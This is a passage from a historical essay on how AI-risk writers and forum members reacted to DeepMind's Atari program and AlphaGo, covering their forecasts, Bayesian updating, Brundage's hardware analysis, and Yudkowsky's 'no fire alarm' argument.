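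Another member asked Legg for a follow-up. This was probably Alexander Kruel, who had interviewed Legg for LessWrong in 2011. Legg replied that DeepMind was not doing any media at the time and that he could not comment further. The member then posted on the forum the questions he had wanted to ask, in case Legg could answer them later:

- Had Legg's opinion of the risks of AGI changed since 2011?
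- Could he comment on the ethics board?
- How far did people at DeepMind and Google agree with MIRI's general position?
- Did he believe that Google would create an AGI?
- Did he have any comments for the LessWrong community about the purchase?

None of the questions was about the Atari program. Members wondered whether DeepMind could reclaim its intellectual property if Google sidelined the board, and one doubted that the company would get past Google's "army of lawyers".

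The purchase also brought LessWrong publicity. In the 2011 interview, Legg had called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", and newspapers now repeated this. When the *Huffington Post* linked to the interview on 29 January, a member wrote that it was probably the most prominent publication to link to the forum so far.

Muehlhauser showed the same priorities in MIRI's newsletter of 17 February 2014. He described Google's purchase of DeepMind, for about $400 million, and the "rumored" ethics board as the big AI news of the previous month. He told readers that Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and took AI risk "quite seriously", and that he was far from the only safety-conscious person at DeepMind. Muehlhauser did not mention the Atari program, but he evidently cared a great deal about what the builders of any future AGI believed.

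Sandberg, at FHI, felt much the same in 2015. "We are happy that they are among the most likely to do it," he told Khatchadourian about DeepMind's chances of building AGI. He was happy because people there recognised that there were some problems. He may have based his estimate of their chances on the company's staff and Google's money as much as on DeepMind's results.

### *Superintelligence* and its readers

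Bostrom's book came out seven months after the Atari paper. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, summarised the book's opening survey of AI for people reading it together online. The survey covered the move from symbol manipulation to neural networks and genetic algorithms, the strength of computers at board games, and everyday uses such as hearing aids, route-finders and face recognition. Grace's summary does not mention DeepMind or Atari.

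Bostrom's omission of the result is weak evidence that he thought it unimportant. Muehlhauser told Karnofsky in October 2013 that he was starting a group to read a "near-complete draft" of the book, and by February 2014 Muehlhauser had read it three times. Bostrom had therefore written most of the book before DeepMind released the paper, though he could still have added a paragraph.

Muehlhauser himself thought the book said too little about such work. In the reading group that autumn, he remarked that its section on AI was very short and said little about possible paths to superintelligence. He wrote that he might have mentioned deep learning, along with the hypothesis that the human neocortex, the brain's outer layer, uses a single learning algorithm for many tasks. He also suggested the Arcade Learning Environment, the collection of Atari games on which Mnih and colleagues had tested DQN,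 "as a nice test for increasingly general intelligence algorithms". These were casual suggestions, and he ended the list with "Or whatever".

Another participant took the idea further, asking whether deep learning and similar methods could "go all the way with relatively modest theoretical insight". The consensus seemed to be "probably not". But the participant pointed out that deep learning had gained few theoretical insights between 1999 and 2014, and that computer game-playing had also advanced without many new ideas. If AI continued to progress like this, it might be hard to see AGI coming, because the experiments of the day would not show how much was still missing. This was a serious argument about what deep learning might mean for AGI, made well over a year before AlphaGo, but it did not depend on the Atari results and included no dates.

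### The *Nature* paper

The *Nature* paper of February 2015 led people on LessWrong to discuss the program itself. One commenter called it "an impressive first step towards AGI". The commenter admitted that the games were not very cerebral, but noted that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess, while DeepMind did not need to change its program's settings between games. The commenter also wondered whether a network could play one game on different maps without retraining, and expected this to be a lot harder.

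Another member was surprised by how simple the program was. After about sixty years of AI research, some 500 lines of code could beat humans at a range of tasks, and anyone with a reasonable mathematical background could understand them. Two replies gave roughly the same explanation. The learning algorithms had not changed much since the mid-1980s, but computers had become many times faster, graphics chips had added a further speedup of 30 to 100 times, and there was far more data.

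A more sceptical member warned that the simplicity was deceptive. Before training starts, the designers must choose many settings, called hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, the size of the filters and the learning rate. A bad choice can stop a network from learning at all, and the values in the papers that announced better-than-human results often "seem to appear out of nowhere". The objection matters for any claim of generality because, if people had to search for settings that worked, some of the intelligence was theirs.

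One participant used to think Kurzweil was a fool for believing that intelligent machines would somehow follow once computation was cheap enough, but now wrote that "he'll turn out to be right" was a real possibility. The participant had moved towards the view that hardware matters more than new ideas, but did not quantify this shift and did not write for any institute.

MIRI's own publications that winter were about other topics. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) contributed to the public argument that Bostrom's book had started, and expressed the fear that most people would learn from the press coverage only that Stephen Hawking found AI scary. Five weeks after the *Nature* paper, Muehlhauser (2015) shared news of research jobs at Cambridge and FHI in MIRI's *April 2015 newsletter*. He did not mention DQN, but the paper was no longer news by then, so the omission proves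 little. In June, Jacob Cannell, an independent writer, published LessWrong's most substantial essay of the year on what deep learning implied for AGI.

### Goertzel's verdict

Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog, was trying to build an AGI himself. Legg had worked for him at the company Webmind from 1999 to 2001. When people asked Goertzel about the *Nature* results, he replied in a short post, *Google DeepMind's new Video Game AI* (Goertzel, 2015). He called the program "certainly cool" and praised the brilliance behind it, but considered it "just good solid work in deep reinforcement learning" rather than a breakthrough.

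Goertzel objected that Atari games form a small and special domain. Even with the same settings for all 49 games, DeepMind could have tuned those settings to games of this type. A program can also do well in these games without tracking much that it would have to track in a messier world. He therefore proposed a harder test, in which a system would have to learn new domains and not just new games. He guessed that deep learning and deep reinforcement learning were "only a moderate-sized fraction" of what human-level cognition requires.

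He had made a similar argument in the spring of 2014. He conceded that deep learning on large computers could solve many hard problems, but said researchers had concentrated on those problems because the methods suited them. He thought the same methods would not be much use for working as a bicycle messenger on a crowded New York street or writing a newspaper article about a new situation.

Goertzel had a competing design to defend, OpenCog, and in October 2015 he was planning to recruit 500 to 1,000 people to it in the hope of outpacing DeepMind. But his point about tuning does not depend on his motives. He was also glad that DeepMind was still pursuing AGI in its own way after Google bought it, instead of improving Google's search and advertising.

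### Why they wrote so little

Perhaps AI-risk writers agreed with Goertzel that the result was too narrow to matter, and they would have had good reason to. Hassabis himself was clear about the program's weaknesses when he spoke at the Royal Society in 2015. Khatchadourian, who was there, wrote that it still failed "hopelessly" at tasks that required long-range planning, knowledge about the world or the ability to defer rewards. DeepMind was still working on transfer learning, or applying what a system has learned in one situation to another.

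However, there is little direct evidence that they were silent because they thought the program was too narrow. Goertzel, who argued that it was narrow, was not one of the silent writers. Muehlhauser ranked DeepMind's work above OpenCog's and recommended the Atari games as a test of general intelligence. Sandberg expected DeepMind to be among the most likely to succeed. Muehlhauser and Sandberg would hardly have said these things if they had dismissed the program as a toy.

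Or they may have thought that current methods had little bearing on the problem they were trying to solve. The best evidence is the meeting with Karnofsky, two months before the Atari paper. According to the transcript Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" with results that would make its AI safe, because the builders would have to make safety a major concern from the start. Existing programs roughly like DQN made him only "a little nervous", as long as they did not modify themselves.

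A commenter on *Google may be trying to take over the world* similarly wrote that a self-improving AGI would need an internal representation of its beliefs that it could carry over from one version to the next, "which is why nobody really worries too much about neural networks self-improving". The commenter did not work for MIRI and disliked its rhetoric, so "nobody" is at most evidence of opinion on the forum. The commenter also expected people to use "the first reinforcement or value learning AGIs" to design more capable ones. Someone could therefore believe that reinforcement learning might lead to AGI and still think that the danger would come from a later and different kind of system.

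This second explanation fits MIRI's research well, since the agenda it published in 2014 concerned idealised reasoning rather than any existing program. But it does not explain why nobody revised a timeline in public. A person could think DQN was useless for the theory of safe AI and still conclude from it that AGI would come sooner.

They may not have been surprised. How far a result should change a forecast depends on how much more likely it was if the forecast is right than if it is wrong. Suppose that someone gives a 50% chance to AGI before 2040. If they think a program like DQN was 90% likely to appear by 2013 in a world where AGI comes that soon, and 80% likely in a world where it comes later, then its appearance should raise their estimate only to

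$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 53\%$$

If the two figures were 60% and 20%, the estimate should rise to 75%. Legg had forecast a proto-AGI that would learn nearly everything it could do, and Muehlhauser already thought machine learning would probably be part of the easiest route to AGI. People with such expectations may have found DQN roughly on schedule. But these writers do not seem to have published forecasts for video games as Bostrom had for Go, so we cannot check this.

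MIRI's staff also had less reason than before to comment on AI news. Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that he had moved MIRI's focus from strategy to technical research at the beginning of 2013, partly because FHI and other groups were now doing strategy work.

At FHI, Bostrom was still careful about dates in 2015. He told Khatchadourian only that it was "not a ridiculous prospect" that human-level AI could arrive within the lifetime of people alive today. He based this partly on his survey with Müller, which predated the Atari paper. Some academic researchers whom Khatchadourian interviewed were more willing to say their views had changed. Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, had felt 25 years earlier that there were "gaping holes" in the field's knowledge, but he no longer did. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said that almost all the colleagues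 he had spoken to had seen progress they did not expect. Both were talking about AI in general, not Atari in particular. Hinton, who had done more than almost anyone to make deep learning work, still expected AI "no sooner than 2070".

Yudkowsky used the Atari program as evidence in an argument with Hanson about takeoff, but not until 2016, when AlphaGo was being widely discussed.

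## Did AlphaGo mean that AGI was near?

On 27 January 2016, when news of Fan Hui's defeat came out, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that the result was a sign AGI might not be far away. Nobody at MIRI or FHI seems to have said anything comparable in public when the Atari papers appeared.

### Yudkowsky's post

He began with false alarms. People sometimes asked him what would suggest that little time remained, and he thought nonprofessionals took fright too easily. Deep Blue's win over the chess champion Garry Kasparov had not been such a sign, and neither were robotic cars, but AlphaGo was. His argument ran roughly like this:

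1. Go is very hard for the search techniques that work in chess.
2. Human masters learn to play it intuitively. They can do so because the learning procedure of the human cortex generalises well, meaning that it works on many kinds of task.
3. AlphaGo's networks seem to have learned something similar. Without looking ahead at all, they played about as well as programs that simulated thousands of games.
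4. DeepMind had already used a single network design to learn many old computer games, which Yudkowsky called "a previous real sign".
5. Researchers may therefore be getting close to algorithms that generalise as the cortex does.
6. If so, human intelligence must be simpler than it looks, and existing methods have begun to reach its "keystone, foundational aspects".

AlphaGo alarmed Yudkowsky because it implied that intelligence might be easier to build, by any method, than it had seemed. He did not conclude that deep learning itself would produce AGI. In September 2016 he wrote that AlphaGo's existence was "still blowing my mind", because he found it amazing that neural networks worked at all. When a method succeeds despite someone's low opinion of it, they have some reason to think the task was easier than they had supposed.

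Yudkowsky's remark about old computer games shows that by January 2016 he counted DQN as evidence about timelines. But he made it only after a more impressive result had appeared, so it is little evidence of what he thought in 2013 or 2015. He also wrote that he had previously said in private conversation that sharply above-trend Go play by a neural algorithm would be a warning sign. If so, he did not choose the sign after the event, but readers had to take his word for it.

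He overstated one point when he credited DeepMind's researchers with observing that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. Silver and colleagues had written only that people believed such a win was a decade away, and those beliefs may differ from the trend.

Yudkowsky's post gives no probability or date for AGI. He came closest to a date when he mocked everyone who had decided in 2005 that there was no need to worry until 2050, hoping that they had "enjoyed their use of whatever resources they decided not to devote" to alignment. He named a possible next sign, a similar jump in machine programming, "not to human level, but to doing things previously considered impossibly difficult". In 2026, AI agents write most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

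### The replies on LessWrong

In the LessWrong thread *AlphaGo*, one member answered that Yudkowsky's argument "proves too much". When programs first beat professionals at checkers and chess, people could have said that searching through combinations of moves was the foundation of intelligence and that only engineering remained. They could have said it again when Go programs using Monte Carlo tree search reached a strong amateur level. Chess players use the same cortex as Go players, and amateurs use the same cortex as professionals, so Yudkowsky's reasoning would have supported that conclusion each time.

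This is a good objection to the step from Go to the foundations of intelligence, because a program can beat people without working as they do. It is a weaker objection to the contrast with Deep Blue, which Yudkowsky drew because methods similar to AlphaGo's had worked on several kinds of task, whereas chess-style search had failed at Go. The critic replied that the range of tasks was still small. People can learn from a single example, with little guidance, or while their surroundings change, but the critic argued that researchers could get neural networks to do this only "with massive task-specific engineering".

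Others pointed out that Go suits computers well. The game involves no chance, both players see the whole board, and a program can generate as many practice games as needed by playing itself. One member thought AlphaGo was a big deal for Go but not for AGI, and doubted that its techniques would work as well in domains with chance and hidden information. The member added that AlphaGo was a significant engineering step if AGI required large, fast neural networks, but had probably brought AGI little closer if it required an undiscovered "master algorithm".

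Go also makes it easy to decide which actions deserve credit for a result. In self-play, AlphaGo credited or blamed every move for the final result. In most of life, rewards come late and not at the end of short, separate games. One member thought AGI would need something more like regret, the realisation that "I should be more careful in these kinds of situations", and wrote that DeepMind's work "does not contribute at all to solving AI". When others objected that assigning credit was not trivial even in Go, the member admitted to exaggerating somewhat.

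Another member thought AlphaGo was neither stronger nor weaker evidence than the ImageNet success of 2012. A convolutional network that can tell hundreds of dog breeds apart can also learn which patterns of stones go with good moves, so Go had turned out to be a game of pattern recognition. If that is right, anyone who had shortened their timeline in 2012 had little reason to shorten it again, but anyone who had ignored ImageNet could not use the comparison to ignore AlphaGo too. The same member thought AlphaGo showed that AI could now learn to beat people at any task, given enough training data. A critic replied that there may never be enough data for some tasks, since data about the American economy of the 1950s, for example, may be of little use today.

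One participant disagreed with nearly everyone else and called AlphaGo "another sign that AGI is near". To answer the complaint that neural networks need far more data than people, the participant estimated how much Go a professional sees. By age 30, a professional might have played for 40,000 hours and studied many published games, for a total of 100,000 to a million games, or 20 to 200 million positions. AlphaGo had learned from 160,000 human games with 29 million positions. The participant argued that the amounts were similar and that the main difference was that a machine could compress a lifetime of practice into a couple of weeks.

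Someone objected that 100,000 games in ten years is 27 a day. The reply was that pupils at Go schools play, watch or skim games all day long. A bigger problem is that the comparison leaves out the 30 million games of self-play used to train the value network. That is 30 times the highest estimate for a human professional, so AlphaGo did need much more experience, though it could easily generate most of it by playing itself.

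Ilya Shpitser, who worked on machine learning, was the most persistent sceptic. He thought AlphaGo should move his beliefs about AGI "very little in a sooner direction", and he found self-driving cars more interesting because Go avoids the difficulties of hardware, law and economics. He would worry when companies had strong financial reasons to keep improving systems that act in the real world. Another member asked him by what years he thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, and he said only that his beliefs were "centered fairly far out".

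Shpitser also complained that members were changing their minds because of Yudkowsky, not because experts had changed theirs. He summarized their reaction as "EY said X on facebook, time for me to change my opinion". Another member asked who had said that, and a third answered that Yudkowsky had simply made a good argument. At least one participant did respond to Yudkowsky's post rather than DeepMind's paper, writing that "Eliezer's commentary convinced me to be worried", but may well have found the argument sound. Members also took several critical comments seriously, which does not suggest that the forum simply deferred to its founder.

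### What did researchers elsewhere think?

AI researchers outside the forum were impressed, but they drew narrower conclusions. Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, collected comments for the Future of Life Institute from four of them, none of whom mentioned a date for AGI. Francesca Rossi of IBM had not expected computers to master Go so soon, but she thought the techniques were general enough to use outside games. Bart Selman considered AlphaGo a more significant advance in machine learning than Deep Blue because it was the first clear hybrid of deep learning and search. Russell could not yet say whether it was as big an event as Kasparov's defeat, since Fan Hui was not the world champion. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, said that many experts had not expected AI to crack Go within the next decade.

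John Langford of Microsoft Research was harsher about public claims that "true AI" no longer needed any big breakthroughs. He replied in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI* that the truth was "nowhere close". He noted that Monte Carlo tree search had long been known to work unusually well in Go, so it was unclear whether AlphaGo's method would work even in other board games.

Bostrom's forecast for Go had just failed, but he does not seem to have argued from AlphaGo that AGI would come sooner. In slides for a Future of Life Institute conference, Bostrom (2017) showed how Lee Sedol's remarks had changed. In February 2016 Lee was confident that he could win "at least this time". He said he was very surprised after the first game, speechless after the second and powerless after the third. Bostrom then discussed what would happen "if human level general AI is developed", without saying when.

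### Brundage on hardware, data and effort

Miles Brundage, who studied AI forecasting and joined FHI later that year, published a detailed analysis of AlphaGo on his blog on 28 February 2016, ten days before the first game against Lee. He regularly published forecasts with probabilities and checked them afterwards, as in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). He agreed that AlphaGo was impressive but argued that people should adjust for hardware, data and effort before treating it as a leap in algorithms.

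The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program on record. Even the single-machine version that DeepMind compared with rival programs had 48 processors and eight graphics chips. With one graphics chip instead of eight, its rating fell to around 2,200, not very far above the 1,929 of Crazy Stone, an older program. Brundage concluded that nobody could tell how much stronger AlphaGo was than its rivals on equal hardware. It was probably somewhat stronger, but by much less than DeepMind's comparison suggested.

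He was right that AlphaGo needed its chips, but this does not mean that older programs could have used them equally well. Going from one graphics chip to eight, which is three doublings, gained AlphaGo roughly 700 points. Grace had found gains of about 100 points per doubling of computation in older programs. AlphaGo gained so much more because the extra chips ran its policy and value networks, and Crazy Stone had no such networks. The new algorithm made the hardware useful, so we cannot neatly divide the improvement between algorithm and hardware.

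Other teams' Go programs were already improving with neural networks before DeepMind announced its result. At Facebook, one or two researchers had built darkforest, whose best version had climbed two or three amateur ranks in a few months. An experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached about 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly after its makers added neural networks. AlphaGo was the largest of several jumps that came from much the same idea, which makes it less surprising. This does not weaken Yudkowsky's argument much, because he cared about how far neural methods could go, not which company used them.

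Brundage also noted that DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, including David Silver and Aja Huang, who were experts in computer Go. The team had chosen the training stages with Go in mind and designed some features of the position by hand. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied the existing DQN algorithm to Go and got the same result. When many of the best people in a field work hard on one problem with a lot of money, progress should not be very surprising.

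He thought DeepMind had so far demonstrated "general approaches for building narrow systems", and that success at this did not imply much progress towards a general system. In his view, a general system would need transfer learning, which had not yet seen a breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo. Even so, he took the result as further evidence that deep reinforcement learning improves with more hardware and data. In February 2016 he asked whether people should be surprised if Google soon announced a personal assistant with a strong command of language, trained on its massive datasets, and he found the question difficult to answer.

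Brundage also said in advance what would change his mind. If AlphaGo beat Lee, he wrote, people should become more confident that deep reinforcement learning would scale, and if DeepMind reached the same strength through self-play alone, they should raise their estimate of how general its methods were. Both had happened by October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero appeared. By his own standard, he should have been more impressed then than when he wrote.

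Constantin's *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) repeated Brundage's point a year later, noting that AlphaGo used much more hardware and data than its predecessors. This was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* measured the computation used to train the largest AI systems, from Hinton's ImageNet network of 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, and found that it had grown about tenfold each year, or 300,000-fold in total. Better chips explained part of this growth, but the main reason was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Forecasters who subtracted hardware to isolate progress in algorithms were therefore leaving out much of what drove AI forward. Total progress matters for a timeline, at least for as long as spending can keep growing.

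### How far should it have moved a forecast?

The disagreement is easier to see with numbers, although nobody in the LessWrong thread supplied any. The following ones are purely illustrative. Suppose that in 2015 someone gave a 20% probability to $F$, the hypothesis that only a few breakthroughs remained before AGI. Let $G$ be the event that a program beats a professional Go player by 2016. Suppose the person thought $G$ had a probability of 0.4 if $F$ was true and 0.1 if it was false. Bayes' rule, written with odds, gives

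$$\frac{P(F \mid G)}{P(\text{not } F \mid G)} = \frac{0.4}{0.1} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 1$$

Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%, so a single result has raised the estimate from 20% to 50%. But the answer depends heavily on the two likelihoods:

| Chance of the Go result if few breakthroughs remain | Chance if many remain | New probability that few remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 67% |
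| 0.4 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 20% |

Yudkowsky's argument belongs near the top of the table, because he thought a neural program would be unlikely to play Go so well so soon unless human intelligence was fairly simple. The member's objection that Yudkowsky's argument proved too much belongs near the bottom, since on that view computers might master Go early just because the game suits them. Brundage's points about hardware and effort fit the row with 0.8 and 0.5, because a large and expensive team was likely to succeed in either case.

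Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters. Likelihoods of 0.04 and 0.01 also give 50%, while 0.04 and 0.04 leave the estimate at 20%. Both pairs make the result very surprising, so a very surprising result may provide no evidence about AGI. Getting from $F$ to a date also requires estimating how many breakthroughs "a few" is and how long each will take, which Yudkowsky's post did not attempt.

### Was the win a surprise?

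People who remember AlphaGo as a shock often conflate the January 2016 announcement that it had beaten Fan Hui with its victory over Lee Sedol that March.

The best record of expectations before the announcement comes from Metaculus, a website that averages people's forecasts. On 22 December 2015, while DeepMind's October win was still secret, it opened the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Metaculus, 2015). Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) that the forecast rose from 30% before the announcement to 90% afterwards. He explained that it stayed below 100% partly because people disagreed about whether the Fan Hui match was official enough to count.

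That is a big update, but 30% is not a tiny probability, especially for a question that covered a single year. Someone who expected the milestone in 2018 could reasonably have given a lower probability.

Experts had also disagreed about when computers would surpass humans at Go. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had guessed that it would take about ten years. Michael Bowling, who had helped to solve a form of poker, told Brundage a year before the announcement that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, about a year too early. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey on the question. The announcement clearly surprised many people, but nobody had established that experts as a group expected to wait until the mid-2020s.

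By March 2016 AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was well known, but it was unclear whether it could beat Lee Sedol, a much stronger player. In a 2021 discussion of how suddenly AI might progress, Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee. He said he had not disagreed, had bet accordingly and had changed his mind afterwards.

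A commenter looked up the forecasts for the match, which they thought mattered because Yudkowsky was using AlphaGo as an example of a development that good forecasters had missed. The day before the first game, the forecast on Good Judgment Open was a 65% chance that AlphaGo would win, and it had been fairly stable since early February. The Metaculus forecast was 64%. The archived page of Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) gives a final figure of 98% from 571 forecasters, but this was not a prediction made before the match, because the question stayed open until 12 March, by which time AlphaGo had won two games.

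Yudkowsky replied that both websites were open to everyone and that he had meant superforecasters. He was surprised that his memory could be so wrong when he had bet his own money on the match. He linked to a comment on Good Judgment Open by a superforecaster who had lowered AlphaGo's chances from 10% to 5%. One comment does not establish what superforecasters thought as a group, and this forecaster admitted that his recent scores had been "awful" compared with the consensus. Yudkowsky's figure of 20% remains unconfirmed, and the general public on these websites did expect AlphaGo to win.

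The superforecaster gave careful reasons for doubting that AlphaGo would beat Lee. Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional, Lee was a much stronger 9-dan, and Fan had beaten AlphaGo twice in informal games. In chess, nine years had passed between the first computer win over an International Master and Kasparov's defeat, so five months seemed far too short to go from beating Fan to beating Lee. Another user replied that DeepMind was unlikely to have offered a million dollars and chosen a date in March if it expected to lose. The superforecaster did not want to read much into that.

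DeepMind's later ratings show where the forecast went wrong. Brundage put Lee's strength at around 3,500. The October version of AlphaGo, at 3,144, would then have had about an 11% chance in each game. If the games are independent and $p$ is the chance of winning one, the chance of winning at least three out of five is

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

With $p$ at 0.11, this is about 1%. The superforecaster had also given the October version of AlphaGo a 1% chance, then added a few points for improvement. But the March version, rated 3,739, had about an 80% chance of winning each game, which gives 94% for the match. The forecaster had judged the October version accurately but badly underestimated how much DeepMind could improve it in five months.

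Brundage had tried to estimate that improvement. DeepMind had tested how AlphaGo's rating rose with more graphics chips when it had two seconds per move. He extrapolated from those results to five minutes per move, about 150 times as long, and found that the extra time alone might bring AlphaGo to Lee's level. He also took Hassabis's confidence as evidence, since Hassabis could see how the current version did against the old one. He concluded that AlphaGo had "a very good chance" of winning.

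Once AlphaGo was two games ahead, forecasters may have become too confident in it. The 73 forecasters who answered *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* (Metaculus) put the chance at 25%, or about 9% for each game. Lee won the fourth game, which is weak evidence that 25% was too low. Opinion had shifted quickly, as forecasters had given Lee about a one-in-three chance of winning the match the week before.

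Most of the surprise therefore came in January, when people learned that neural networks had already brought a program to professional level. Yudkowsky's Facebook post was about that news. His mistaken or unconfirmed memory of the March odds does not undermine that post, but it does weaken his later use of the Lee match to show that superforecasters had failed.

### No fire alarm

On 13 October 2017, five days before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke slowly entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups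 failed to react.

Yudkowsky thought that people who see smoke under a door hesitate to leave because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than the smoke, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argued that AGI would never come with a signal like this, and that people who put off work on alignment until AGI was clearly close were waiting for one.

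Part of his case was historical. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. He argued that if the people doing the work could be so wrong, outsiders were even less likely to see a breakthrough coming.

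He also doubted that confident sceptics had any model of progress. At a conference he had asked a panel of eminent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One chose high scores on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in which a reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. The best programs were scoring 50% to 60%, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80% or 90% in time. Within months a program reached about 70%, which did not refute the prediction but made it look much less safe.

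In January 2016 Yudkowsky had called AlphaGo a sign that the remaining time might be short, but now he wrote that no sign short of AGI itself would settle the matter. He reconciled the two positions by saying that AlphaGo might be smoke but was not an alarm. He still thought that it used relatively general techniques and had shown the human cortex to be easier to match than he had expected. But he accepted that anyone could argue, as the critic on LessWrong had, that Go had merely turned out to be easy for narrow methods. There were no past cases to show how long after a Go victory AGI usually arrives.

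The essay and the post are consistent on this point. A result can raise one person's estimate from 20% to 50% and leave another's at 20% because they assign it different likelihoods, so there is no common signal on which both will act. In the LessWrong thread, for example, people who had all seen the same news concluded anything from "AGI is near" to almost nothing.

But his confidence had changed. In his 2016 post, he contrasted AlphaGo with Deep Blue by writing, "This is." In his 2017 essay, he asked whether AlphaGo meant AGI within ten years and answered, "I don't actually know that. Neither do you." He was not withdrawing a forecast, since the post had never said ten years, but its readers could easily have formed a firmer impression than the essay supported.

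Yudkowsky predicted that after the next breakthrough, people would still not know how many more were needed and would be in "pretty much the same epistemic state as before". That is also in some tension with his claim that he had learned something from AlphaGo about how hard the problem was. One reader defended the prediction with a 20-sided die. If you roll until you get a 1, you should expect to need 20 more rolls however long you have been rolling, even just before the 1 comes up. That is correct if you know how many sides the die has. But learning about the problem's difficulty is more like learning that the die may have fewer sides than you thought, which should change a forecast even if the forecast remains very uncertain.

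Another reader, almost certainly Constantin, expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did and thought his reasoning about secret progress was not "probabilistic enough". The reader granted that a laboratory might secretly have strong AI, but argued that the absence of any evidence for this was still weak evidence against it. Someone else asked who had ever named Go as something we would see shortly before the end, as the essay claimed people had. One participant replied that it had been on their own list, and that AlphaGo had made them far more worried, though less so than many people they had talked to.

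Yudkowsky thought leading researchers would finally be convinced by an AI that seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation". He equated this with "actually being an AGI already", and so thought it could not serve as a warning. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, a reader returned to the essay and wrote that the chatbot seemed pretty smart in conversation, so either it was already an AGI or that impression was wrong.

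## What did the Go match show about superhuman AI and the speed of takeoff?

Yudkowsky's January 2016 post was about how soon AGI might come. During AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol that March, he wrote a second long post, about what it is like to face an opponent smarter than you and how suddenly such opponents might appear. In this post, *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) used the match to illustrate ideas he already held about AGI. He wrote it after the second game and put it on Facebook while AlphaGo was winning the third. The Future of Life Institute republished it on 15 March, with corrections he had added after AlphaGo lost the fourth.

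### Winning by a little

Professionals who analysed the first two games thought Lee did well for a long time before play shifted towards AlphaGo. Yudkowsky suspected instead that Lee's chance of winning had fallen steadily from early on, as he made small mistakes that human observers could not see, while the board still looked even to them. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on results of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin, so it did not play for a large lead in points.

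Suppose, for example, that AlphaGo is choosing between a cautious move that wins 94% of the time, by 1.5 points, and an ambitious move that wins 90% of the time, by 12 points. If either move fails, AlphaGo loses by 10 points.

| Move | Average margin in points | Average result, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.94 × 1.5 − 0.06 × 10 = 0.81 | 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88 |
| Ambitious | 0.90 × 12 − 0.10 × 10 = 9.8 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |

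The ambitious move has the larger average margin, but AlphaGo makes the cautious one because that move loses 6 games in 100 instead of 10. A spectator counting territory sees AlphaGo give up more than ten points for no apparent reason.

Yudkowsky called this an unforeseen maximum. People give a machine a goal and expect it to reach the goal in a familiar way, but the best way lacks something they took for granted. Go players expected a strong opponent to build a visible lead, because a lead usually goes with winning in games between people. AlphaGo's goal didn't include having a lead, so it gave the lead up whenever this made a win more certain. Yudkowsky had expressed this worry in 2006 about Hibbard's proposed machine that would pursue human happiness.

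The match clearly illustrates the idea but is weak evidence that the idea will matter for AGI. DeepMind had published AlphaGo's objective in January, so a careful reader could have predicted narrow wins. Yudkowsky described the surprise of spectators, but his fear is that AGI will surprise its own designers.

### Moves that people cannot judge

When some professionals thought AlphaGo was making mistakes, Yudkowsky wrote "Ha ha". He believed AlphaGo had become instrumentally efficient compared with people, meaning they could not tell when a different move would have served its goal better. An efficient player need not be perfect. Yudkowsky compared AlphaGo's moves to share prices, which sometimes change a lot, but in directions an ordinary investor cannot predict.

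The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let $W(m)$ be the true chance of winning after a move $m$, and suppose that AlphaGo plays $y$ where you would have played $x$. If AlphaGo were perfect, $W(y)$ would be at least as high as $W(x)$ for every possible $x$. Efficiency requires only that

$$\mathbb{E}[W(y) \mid K] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[W(x) \mid K]$$

for every alternative $x$ that you can name, where $K$ is everything you know, including the fact that AlphaGo chose $y$. If you had been sure that $x$ was better, you should conclude that you overrated $x$ or underrated $y$.

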